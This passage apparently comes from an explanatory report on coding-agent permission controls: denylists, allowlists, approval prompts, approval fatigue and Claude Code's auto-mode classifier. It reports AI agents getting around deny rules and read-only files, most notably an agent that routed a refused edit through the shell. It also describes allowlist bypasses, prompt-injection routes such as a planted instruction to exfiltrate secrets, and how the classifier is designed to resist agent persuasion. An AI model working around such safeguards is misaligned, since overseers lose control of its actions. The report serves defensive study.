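There is some support for this reply. Anthropic's documentation describes a deny rule as covering "the invocation Claude usually produces", which is what matters for an accident. Chen and Lin also found that well-known commands were generally less likely to get past a list, and an agent that isn't looking for a gap will probably choose a well-known command. But they found an exception for deletion, which more lists target than any other operation. Well-known deletion commands were about as likely to get past a list as obscure ones.

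Deny rules still apply in unguarded mode. The main exception is a mod, an add-on that can take part in permission decisions. On a machine without an organization's managed settings or login, a mod can approve a command that a deny rule refuses.

Anthropic relies on a fixed check for a few extreme cases. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves a command that Claude Code recognizes as deleting a critical path, such as `rm -rf ~`, which would erase the user's home directory. By default, even auto mode handles these commands separately instead of sending them to the classifier. Users can turn off the permission prompt in unguarded mode. A fixed pattern suits these commands because they have a standard form, cause great damage and are almost never what the user wants.

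The evidence against the reply comes from ordinary work. tumeden's agent got past the denylist by putting one variable in front of a plain npm command. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a training project with its code in one repository and its teaching material in another. A deny rule was supposed to keep the agent from editing a folder named `content` in the code repository. When the harness refused an edit, the agent said it would make the same change through the shell, and did. It later wrote, "I should have asked first," and admitted that it had worked around the rule more than once.

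The rule in this case applied to Claude Code's file-editing tools, so it wasn't a typical denylist entry for shell commands. It also covered shell commands that Claude Code recognizes as writing to a file, but such rules don't cover Python scripts like the one the agent used. Bell Main doesn't think the agent was malicious. She thinks it took the rule literally, as a ban on a tool, and ignored the rule's purpose of protecting the files. Lim and Neo's agents similarly worked around read-only files.

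When a denylist blocks a command that an agent tried by mistake, the agent may start looking for another way to do the same thing. The denylist may catch the first command because it is the obvious one, but the agent's next attempt is more likely to be one of the hundreds of commands that the list's author left out. Telling the agent why a rule exists might help, and Codex lets authors attach a reason to a rule, but Bell Main's account doesn't include a test of this.

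Her rule also had a fault that appeared in ordinary use. Its path was relative to the current directory, so when the session moved to the other repository, which also had a `content` folder, the rule applied to that folder instead. It blocked edits the agent was supposed to make and left the original folder unprotected. A rule protecting the code repository's `.env` file had the same fault. Nobody noticed until the first rule blocked legitimate work, because a rule that fails to match produces no error. Bell Main's team decided to test the corrected rule from several directories, with both an ordinary edit and a write through the shell, before relying on it.

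Nobody knows how many accidents a denylist prevents in everyday use. Chen and Lin tested lists against commands and did not observe agents at work. User reports can't be used to estimate a rate either, because few people write a forum post when a rule prevents an accident.

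## What allowlists permit

With an allowlist, unlike a denylist, an unlisted command does not run automatically. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of default in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as one of eight principles for mechanisms that control access to stored information. The principle, called fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

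### Why refusal is the safer default

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that in a large system, somebody will fail to think carefully about some of the objects that need protection. If the system grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake usually leads to a refusal, which the person who needed access soon notices. If it permits everything except what it explicitly excludes, a mistake usually allows access that nobody intended, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

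Suppose a team writes an allowlist for its tests and forgets the program that checks code style. When the agent tries to run that program, the harness prompts for approval once, and somebody adds the missing entry. Now suppose another team writes a denylist for commands that erase databases and forgets one of them. The team discovers the gap only when the agent runs that command months later, and by then the data may be gone.

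Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, points out that this argument depends on the assumption that denying access is safe. That is mostly true for a coding agent, because a command that doesn't run can't delete anything. But it can be false in the middle of a task. If an agent has stopped a server and the harness refuses the command to restart it, the server stays down.

Most coding tools also soften the default by asking the user about an unlisted command, so the protection depends on the user's answer. When no user is present, OpenCode rejects every request for approval, according to *Harness Engineering*. This has little effect on shell commands while OpenCode's base rule allows them all, but a second version of its engine denies by default.

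### When the check misreads a command

An allowlist can let a dangerous command through because the harness misreads the command, or because a rule covers more than its author meant. Two flaws in Cursor's allowlist check let commands run that were not on the user's list. Both have entries in CVE, a public catalog of software vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Cursor bypasses its allow list to execute arbitrary commands* (2025) describes a flaw in which Cursor did not check every command that a single line could start. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) describes one in which certain commands built into the shell ran without being on the list.

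| Entry | Published | Versions affected | GitHub's score | US government database's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54131 | August 1, 2025 | Before 1.3 | 6.4 (medium) | 8.8 (high) |
| CVE-2026-22708 | January 14, 2026 | Before 2.3 | 7.2 (high) | 9.8 (critical) |

The scores run from 0 to 10. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) explains the first difference. GitHub's score is based on a complex attack that needs high privileges and some action by the user, while the government database's score is based on an easy attack that needs only low privileges and no user action. For the other flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists scores from two different versions of the scoring system, so they are less directly comparable.

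Both flaws affected only people who had switched Cursor to its allowlist, because Cursor asked about every command by default. According to the records, an attacker would exploit them through prompt injection. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed both flaws within days of their publication. It listed no exploitation of either but rated the technical impact of both as total.

Cursor version 1.3 fixed the 2025 flaw and retired the denylist. The next flaw was recorded less than six months later. Users can fix such a flaw by installing an update, without changing their lists.

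Saltzer and Schroeder's point about visible mistakes applies when an entry is missing from the list. A bug in the code that parses commands can instead let too much through, with no refusal to reveal it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to apply their principle to the underlying implementation too. For a command gate, this means treating a command line as unlisted if the harness can't work out what it would run. Claude Code does this by asking for approval of commands it cannot fully parse.

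Cursor doesn't present its allowlist as protection against attackers. In October 2025, Cursor wrote that it did not consider the feature "a security control" but "a best effort system" with possible bypasses. The current documentation no longer uses the phrase "a security control", but the position has hardly changed. In May 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* described the allowlist as "not a security guarantee". By September, that page described all the run modes, including the one with a classifier, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Cursor's reference for the settings file also still says that allowlists are not a security guarantee.

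Cursor nevertheless fixed both flaws and published them as vulnerabilities. Users who choose an allowlist presumably expect it to stop unlisted commands, whatever the documentation calls it. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly distinguished preventing mistakes from providing security. Some systems of their time had enough safeguards against mistakes that any remaining breach was probably deliberate, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought it would be wrong to call those systems secure.

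### When a rule covers too much

An update can't fix a rule that works as written but permits too much. Rules for interpreters are the clearest case. A Claude Code user who wants the agent to run an analysis script might allow `python *`, but this rule lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written. In practice, the agent can then do anything the user's account can do.

An allowlist rule for `npm run build` or `make` specifies a task's name but not the commands it runs. Those are in configuration files that the agent can often edit as part of its ordinary work. Similarly, `npm test` runs whatever code the tests contain. If the agent makes a mistake, allowing `npm test` is still much safer than allowing `python *`, because the harmful step would first have to get into the tests. The difference is small if an attacker controls the agent.

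Tools that run a command inside a project's development environment cause the same problem. Anthropic warns that an allow rule for one of these tools covers whatever command follows the tool's name. It recommends a separate rule, such as `devbox run npm test`, for each inner command.

Vendors' own examples can be broad too. One sample list in Cursor's reference allows `git`, `npm`, `yarn`, `pnpm`, `cargo` and `make`. Cursor matches by prefix, so the entry `git` covers pushing commits as well as listing them, and `npm` covers publishing a package as well as testing it. Such broad entries fit poorly with Cursor's page on run modes, which recommends Allowlist mode for "a small set of trusted repeat actions".

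In Cursor's Auto-review mode, an allowlist entry that covers all of `npm` lets every npm command skip both the sandbox and the classifier. Claude Code's auto mode limits this problem by suspending its broadest allow rules.

Some people write broad rules deliberately. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a sample Claude Code settings file that allows every shell command, so the agent can edit files and run scripts without manual approval. The file also denies web searches and a few common download programs. These denials are meant to block all web access, but they don't cover other programs that can download files.

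The file also turns on the sandbox, which has to provide most of the protection. Another setting already lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt, so the rule that allows every command mainly affects commands outside the sandbox, where a check would be most useful. Leaving that rule out would probably add few prompts and keep some control over those commands.

### How common broad rules are

In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created a shell allow rule, by Anthropic's count. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command. The share of users with a rule was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

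Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether the two smaller figures are percentages of all active users or only of users with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, about 97 percent of users with a rule had one that allowed nearly anything. If they are percentages of users with a rule, about 24 percent of all active users had such a broad rule. The growth figure could also refer to the broad rules alone. Either way, broad rules were common among people who wrote rules.

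Anthropic published these numbers in the article that announced auto mode as the default, and they support its argument for replacing prompts with a classifier. Outside researchers found much lower figures. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public GitHub repositories whose agent setups had at least two types of component, such as hooks and instructions. In 67 of them, or 2.5 percent, the settings allowed every shell command or gave broad access to a program that can run other code. The share was 12.6 percent among the 533 setups with hooks or a settings file.

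The two counts measure different things:

- Anthropic counted users, while Kapner and colleagues counted repositories. Many people may work on one repository, and one person may own several.
- Kapner and colleagues could see only files that somebody had published. Claude Code saves a "don't ask again" rule in a local settings file, which need not be in the public repository.
- Some of the 533 setups may have hooks but no allowlist at all, which lowers the percentage.
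- Their search favored repositories that advertise or distribute agent tools, so the sample doesn't represent ordinary projects.

The lower figures therefore don't contradict Anthropic's, but they suggest that teams seldom publish such broad rules for others to inherit, even if individuals often write them for themselves. Kapner and colleagues didn't assume a broad rule was a mistake, and they didn't measure what agents did with the permission.

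Skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular type of task, can also contain broad permissions. A skill's author can approve certain tools in advance, and 101 of the setups studied (3.8 percent) had a skill that approved tools broadly. In Claude Code, the approval lasts until the user's next message, and deny and ask rules still apply. Even so, a user who installs the skill may be accepting an allow rule that somebody else wrote. In total, 165 setups (6.2 percent) had a broad permission in their settings, a skill or both.

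Judging whether a rule is broad can require detailed knowledge of the tool that applies it. `find`, which searches for files, can also delete files and start other programs, so Kapner and colleagues at first counted a wildcard rule for `find` as permission to run anything. But Claude Code doesn't let such a rule approve those uses. Their scanner and the separate script that checked it both made this error, and correcting it removed 62 findings. Another tool might apply the same rule differently.

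### Why lists get broader

Narrow rules cause prompts, which lead users to write broader rules. Suppose a user allows `python clean.py`. The next day the agent writes `plot.py`, and the harness prompts again. The user allows that script too, then a third, and eventually replaces all three entries with `python *`. Each change removes an interruption, and the user doesn't notice the downside because a rule that allows too much doesn't produce a prompt or an error.

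An allowlist tends to grow unless somebody reviews it, even if everyone who changes it has a good reason at the time. This is a side effect of the advantage that Saltzer and Schroeder described. People quickly notice when the list is too strict and correct it by permitting more, but few notice when it is too generous.

Allowlists also grow when users save their answers to permission prompts. If a Claude Code user approves `npm test` and chooses "don't ask again", the harness saves the rule `npm test *` and normally applies it to all future sessions in that repository. The rule may last for months, although the user looked at only one command in one situation. Saltzer and Schroeder advised skepticism toward designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Claude Code limits the risk somewhat by offering "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the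 new rule would allow.

Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used unguarded mode. Most users had therefore reduced the prompts in some way, but the figure doesn't show how many gave the agent broad access, because it combines users who saved a narrow rule with users who turned off nearly all checks.

The rule formats make narrow permissions hard to write. A user may want to allow downloads from GitHub only, but a pattern that contains the address stops matching if the agent puts an option before the address. Anthropic calls patterns that restrict a command's arguments "fragile". In an allowlist, a failed match causes a prompt, and the easiest way to stop the prompts is to drop the address and allow every use of the download program. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users make errors when they must translate their idea of protection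 into a very different language.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research in which users overwhelmed by prompts often granted too many permissions. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents, including Codex, in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to give users control through frequent prompts or to reduce prompts by having a model review actions, with little transparency or user control.

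The same study reviewed 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions. Twelve try to spare users from writing detailed rules, for example by accepting instructions in plain English or by predicting suitable permissions from the task. A system called MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that will do the job. This would follow another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least privilege, under which each program gets only the access it needs. But none of the 21 systems fully combined low effort for users, formally defined rules and enforcement without AI.

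According to Anthropic, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and its development process no longer depends on manually maintained allowlists.

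## Permission prompts and approval fatigue

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. They argue that these products need human involvement because an instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves much unsaid. The user may also know things that the conversation doesn't contain, such as which server is live. But an approval protects users only if they understand what they are approving, and a single task can produce dozens of approval requests.

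### What a prompt shows

A permission prompt in Claude Code shows the command, a list of answers, and a short description from the agent's tool call. Anthropic removes these descriptions before auto mode's classifier reads a command, so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, but a person answering a prompt still sees them.

To answer a permission prompt well, the person has to work out things it doesn't state: what the command will start, which files and machines it will affect, whether the task calls for it, and whether they could undo it.

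*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of permission prompts that can be hard to judge. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. In the other, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt contains a small shell script that checks for the file, makes the change and then searches for the old and new words, and the user has to read all of it to confirm the edit.

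OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with an approval policy, which sets when Codex must stop and ask the user. Codex often asks because a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, and the user then has to judge whether the task requires the extra access.

### What each answer changes

A prompt for a shell command in Claude Code can offer four answers. According to Anthropic, they have these effects:

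| Answer | Effect on this command | Effect on later commands |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It runs | None |
| Yes, and don't ask again | It runs | A saved rule lets matching commands run in future sessions in the same repository |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | It runs | The classifier replaces most prompts for the session |
| No | It doesn't run | None, but the agent stops unless the user adds a comment |

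How long a saved permission lasts depends on the action and the tool. In Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, while a rule for shell commands stays until somebody removes it. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent lets users approve a tool for the rest of the session. Wang and colleagues object that "always allow" answers only widen an agent's permissions, and that no product they reviewed has a principled way to narrow them again.

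Claude Code leaves out the third answer when an ask rule or a hook forces the prompt, because auto mode would still show that prompt.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. One had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The researchers recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. Claude Code users can make this distinction only in a comment.

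### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 percent. In its August article, Anthropic argues that such a high rate "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively", but concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

That concession matters a great deal. Suppose again that an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous, and that a person answers a prompt for each one:

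- Someone who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake approves 980 commands, or 98 percent.
- Someone who refuses 30 commands at random approves 97 percent. On average, this person stops fewer than one of the 20 dangerous commands.

A careless reviewer can have a lower approval rate than a careful one, so a rate of 97 percent could reflect excellent review or almost none. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic set out to measure this with 1,053 paid testers, who approved most of them. Users may also refuse a command that isn't dangerous because they prefer a different way of doing the task.

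The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable commands as the models improved. Auto mode became available in March, so the group of people who still saw prompts may also have changed. Neither article explains how Anthropic drew its sample.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can present a written plan before it starts to edit files, and users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual actions. People who approve almost every command are clearly willing to reject other things. The gap doesn't measure inattention, though, because a plan covers much more work than one command and so contains more to disagree with, and users can reject it for reasons of taste. Most commands that follow an approved plan should also be acceptable. The figures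 suggest that people find it easier to give useful answers about a plan, because it describes the work the way they think about it.

Approval rates also leave out everyone who has stopped seeing prompts. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in unguarded mode. The product's documentation recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can't damage the user's computer. Some of those sessions may well run in such environments, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. It reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

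New users fully auto-approve about 20 percent of their sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study. Experienced users may trust the agent for good reason, be tired of prompts, or both.

Auto mode is now the usual starting setting, but Anthropic still lists Manual mode as the built-in default for Enterprise plans and for people who pay through its developer console. Many people at large companies therefore still answer permission prompts.

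### What decides an approval

After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The table shows which features of a request affected their decisions.

| Effect on the decision | Feature of the request | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to approve | Only reads | 98.1% |
| | Runs in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
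| | Has a clearly limited scope | 81.3% |
| | Comes from a tool or vendor the person trusts | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards limit risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to approve | Deletes files | 69.2% |
| | Doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never approve | Gives access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Gives access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Uses administrator rights | 56.1% |
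| | Deletes files | 23.4% |

These criteria are sensible, and several depend on context that no pattern rule can take into account. One interviewee would probably decline a request that seemed unrelated to the task. Another, who once received a request from an agent to delete the computer's C drive, asks the agent for the reason behind a deletion and prefers to do any justified deletion by hand.

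The criteria are hard to apply to a line of shell text. To approve read-only actions safely, people must be able to tell which actions are read-only, but a command that starts a script doesn't show whether the script will change anything. Nearly three quarters of the 115 respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 62.6 percent sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

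Of the 107 respondents, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. (Respondents could choose more than one description.) On a separate question, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions. The 47.7 and 70.1 percent figures are hard to reconcile unless many people count a quick look as close attention, which is a reason to treat such self-descriptions with caution.

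People are more careful with risky or unexpected requests. About three quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 63.6 percent do so when a request is unexpected. Time pressure makes people less careful. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Another said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

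### Careful reviewers of code also wave actions through

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 to test whether those who read an agent's code closely also read its commands closely. They asked how often each person approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64 percent said they often did so for at least one type.

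In the survey, careful code review didn't normally come with careful approval of actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

The headline figure sounds worse than the figures for single types of action. Approval without close review was most common for access to the internet and connected tools, at 36 percent, and was 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Wu and colleagues say that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so they don't count it as a mistake. They didn't ask about allowlists, which affect how many prompts a person sees and for which commands.

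However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of code changes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without careful checking, including destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A command gives them much less, because its effects haven't happened yet and may never appear in the code.

Developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve some type of action without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven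 types of action.

A more favorable explanation is that some developers rely on watching the agent instead. In the survey, 57 percent said they followed its output and stepped in when needed. They stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent) or chosen a poor approach (54 percent), and only 34 percent named a risky or destructive command as a reason. Watching is also a poor substitute for a prompt when a command takes effect immediately, since the user would notice that the agent had deleted the wrong directory only after it was gone.

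Both surveys recruited volunteers and relied on their memories. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded about two thirds of them, many because people finished implausibly fast. Neither survey measured what developers did when they saw a prompt, so the percentages describe what developers believe or are willing to admit about themselves.

### How attention declines

Approval fatigue has a long history outside AI. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing apps. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs out of habit if the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Research on browser warnings, however, found that their effect depends strongly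 on their design.

People respond less to a signal as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. It is likely with coding agents because they can show more prompts in an afternoon than a phone shows in months, and the correct answer is nearly always yes. Wu and colleagues cite Bainbridge's related observation from 1983 that as industrial automation fails less often, people get less practice at catching the failures that remain.

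In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit the change. One interviewee, who was concerned about permissions at first, "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar.

Approval fatigue also affects any tool that learns from its users' answers. A system could treat 50 approvals of the same kind of command as a sign that the user wants it to run automatically. If the user approved the last 40 without reading them, the system would learn a preference that doesn't exist. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

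### Can a better prompt help?

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better when the prompt contains more evidence. The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four interfaces and approved or refused 12 actions by an office agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set.

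In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a permission prompt that describes only this last step looks harmless.

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
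|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, plus the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, plus the user's restriction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the outcome | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Participants approved less than half as many unsafe actions with the linked-evidence interface as with the plainest one, but their median decision took twice as long. They also refused slightly more harmless actions. On a standard workload questionnaire, they rated both interfaces with a full history as considerably more demanding to use.

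Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The last two interfaces contain the same information, so only the comparison between them tests whether linking the evidence helps. After statistical adjustment, the linked version had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the experiment was too small to settle whether linking helps.

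These results can be roughly applied to the earlier example of a coding agent's 1,000 commands, 20 of them dangerous, if people behave as they did in the experiment. With the plain prompt, they would approve 11 dangerous commands and refuse about 82 harmless ones. With linked evidence, they would approve about 5 dangerous commands and refuse about 139 harmless ones. They would also spend nearly five more hours on prompts if every decision took the median time. The extra time and refusals may be acceptable for 20 decisions about a production database, but few developers would accept them for every command.

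Real users would probably do worse than the volunteers, who knew that their job was to review actions. Half the actions in the study were also unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend that future studies vary the proportion of unsafe actions. None of the scenarios involved shell commands, and the effects of a command may be harder to summarize than those of an email.

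The linked interface also needs a monitor that correctly traces where each file's contents came from. In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. A person who trusts a clear summary may be less likely to notice what the monitor missed. Hossain and colleagues didn't test how people respond to an incorrect summary.

### Approvals in reports of damaged files

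To study what happens when checks fail, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had misused their access to files or could have done so. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, and the rest demonstrate an attack or describe a weakness. The reports cover 13 agent products, and more than half involve Claude Code or Codex.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, so nobody checked the action. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. (A few cases belong to both groups.) Better-written prompts can't fix the first, more common failure.

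The two problems may still be connected. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything, and some of the reports fit this pattern. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Users also disabled the sandbox because they were repeatedly asked to rerun blocked commands outside it. But a report usually can't show how the user would have answered with fewer prompts.

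The user's review was rarely the only failure. The model contributed to 168 cases and the harness to 218, and many cases had several causes. The numbers also can't be used to estimate how often approvals fail in everyday use, because people post about lost files much more readily than about a deletion they refused, and some reports came from security researchers rather than users who had suffered damage.

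In cases with a known outcome, 40 percent of losses were permanent, even though most users noticed the harm immediately. When a loss was permanent, a prompt before the command was the last chance to prevent it.

### Asking less often

The obvious remedy for too many prompts is to ask only about the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) explores this in a simulation of office tasks, where each prompt makes the simulated user more likely to approve the next. The best policy depended on how quickly the researchers assumed people tire. They concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are about the actions that matter.

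In the same simulation, when the policy asked only about large payments, an attacker could avoid the prompt by splitting a payment into smaller ones. The attack worked every time until the researchers added a limit on the total. A coding agent could pose the same problem without an attacker, because a series of small commands may add up to a change that the user would have refused.

People don't always want to decide in advance what an agent may do. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who could set standing rules set most of them to "ask", so the prompts returned.

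Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the review to the end of the work. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds back every change an agent makes until the user accepts it. The user then sees which files the agent changed, deleted or renamed, as in a diff. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The agents themselves noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

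This works for files but not for a message to a server or a push to a remote, which take effect outside the file system. No one can undo the reading of a secret either, so YoloFS still prompts before an agent opens a sensitive file. The prompt names the file and the operation instead of the command, so the user doesn't have to work out what a shell command would do.

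## How a model judges a command in context

A harness can also reduce permission prompts by sending pending actions to a classifier instead of a person. The classifier can consider context that a pattern rule ignores, such as what the user asked for earlier in the session. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both use a model this way, but they send it different actions and give it different information.

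### Who gets auto mode by default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. On August 14, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In an October 22 update, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week.

In Claude Code, the default now depends less on the plan than on the type of session. Anthropic's documentation gives these starting settings:

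| Session | Starting setting |
|---|---|
| Interactive, on a Pro, Max, Ultra or Team plan | Auto mode |
| Interactive, on an Enterprise plan, an API account or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock | Auto mode since version 2.1.283, Manual mode before |
| Interactive, in an organization with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Manual mode |
| Started by a script, with nobody at the keyboard | Manual mode, in which any call that needs approval fails unless a rule or another program approves it |

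"Interactive" here means a session in a terminal or in VS Code. Users can pick a different setting, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organization. Sessions with older models that don't support auto mode also start in Manual mode.

### Which actions reach the classifier

In auto mode, the harness takes each action through a fixed sequence and stops at the first step that settles it:

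1. It applies the written rules. A deny rule refuses the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule approves it.
2. It approves read-only actions, such as opening a file or searching for text, and edits to files in the working directory.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Anthropic allows edits inside the project without a classifier check because the user can review them later with version control, so routine coding doesn't have to wait for the classifier.

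The second step has exceptions. Even if an allow rule matches, the harness sends an edit to the classifier when it changes project files that hold git's own data, Claude Code's settings, or commands that run whenever a shell starts. Changing these files could affect what runs later or weaken the checks themselves. The harness also prompts the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the working directory.

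Auto mode suspends broad allow rules such as `python *`, so the first step doesn't apply them. The harness leaves the settings file unchanged and applies the rules again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of broad rules "will inevitably be incomplete", and Chen and Lin found a gap in it. A narrow rule can also approve a command with a harmful option that the rule's author didn't anticipate.

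### A fast stage and a slow stage

The classifier that Anthropic described in March works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no, without any reasoning, and its instructions are to "err on the side of blocking". Approved actions run, and flagged actions go to a second stage, which gets the same prompt except that the final instruction asks for careful reasoning.

This saves money because most actions pass the first stage and need no reasoning. The second stage also costs less than it would alone because it can reuse almost all of the processing of the shared prompt.

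The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage blocked, so the only change it can make is to approve some of them. This is why adding it lowered the false-alarm rate but raised the miss rate.

In newer versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's servers can review actions as part of the session's ordinary requests to the model. If the server doesn't support this review, Claude Code sends its own classifier requests instead.

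### What the classifier can and cannot read

The classifier gets the user's messages, the contents of CLAUDE.md, and the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups. The harness removes the agent's prose, its descriptions of its calls, and tool outputs.

Anthropic wants the classifier to judge what the agent does, regardless of the reasons the agent gives. For example, the agent might claim that the user had already implicitly approved a step, or that a server definitely belongs to it.

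Tool outputs are the main route for prompt injection. Suppose a file contains a planted instruction to send the project's `.env` file to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier doesn't receive the file with the instruction, but it can still detect from the conversation that the user never asked the agent to send secrets to that address.

Removing the outputs also removes evidence of where the details in a command came from. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent asks a computing cluster for a list of jobs, then tries to delete the one with the most similar name. The classifier sees the job's name in the deletion command but doesn't see the list, so it can't distinguish a name the agent found from one it made up. It blocks the deletion, which could have removed someone else's job. It would presumably also block the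 deletion if the agent had picked the right job, until the user named it.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The test set had only 52 actions, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

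Claude Code has since begun to give the classifier a few selected facts. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness runs `git status` and passes the result to the classifier. A user's hook can also attach a note to a tool's result, and the classifier treats the note as information from the application. Anthropic's documentation describes these input limits for the requests that Claude Code itself sends, so review on the server may use different material.

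### From the action's effect to the user's permission

The classifier's prompt is a fixed template with three parts that users can change: the environment they trust, the block rules and the exceptions. Users write each part in ordinary sentences, and Anthropic suggests writing them as if describing their company's systems to a new engineer.

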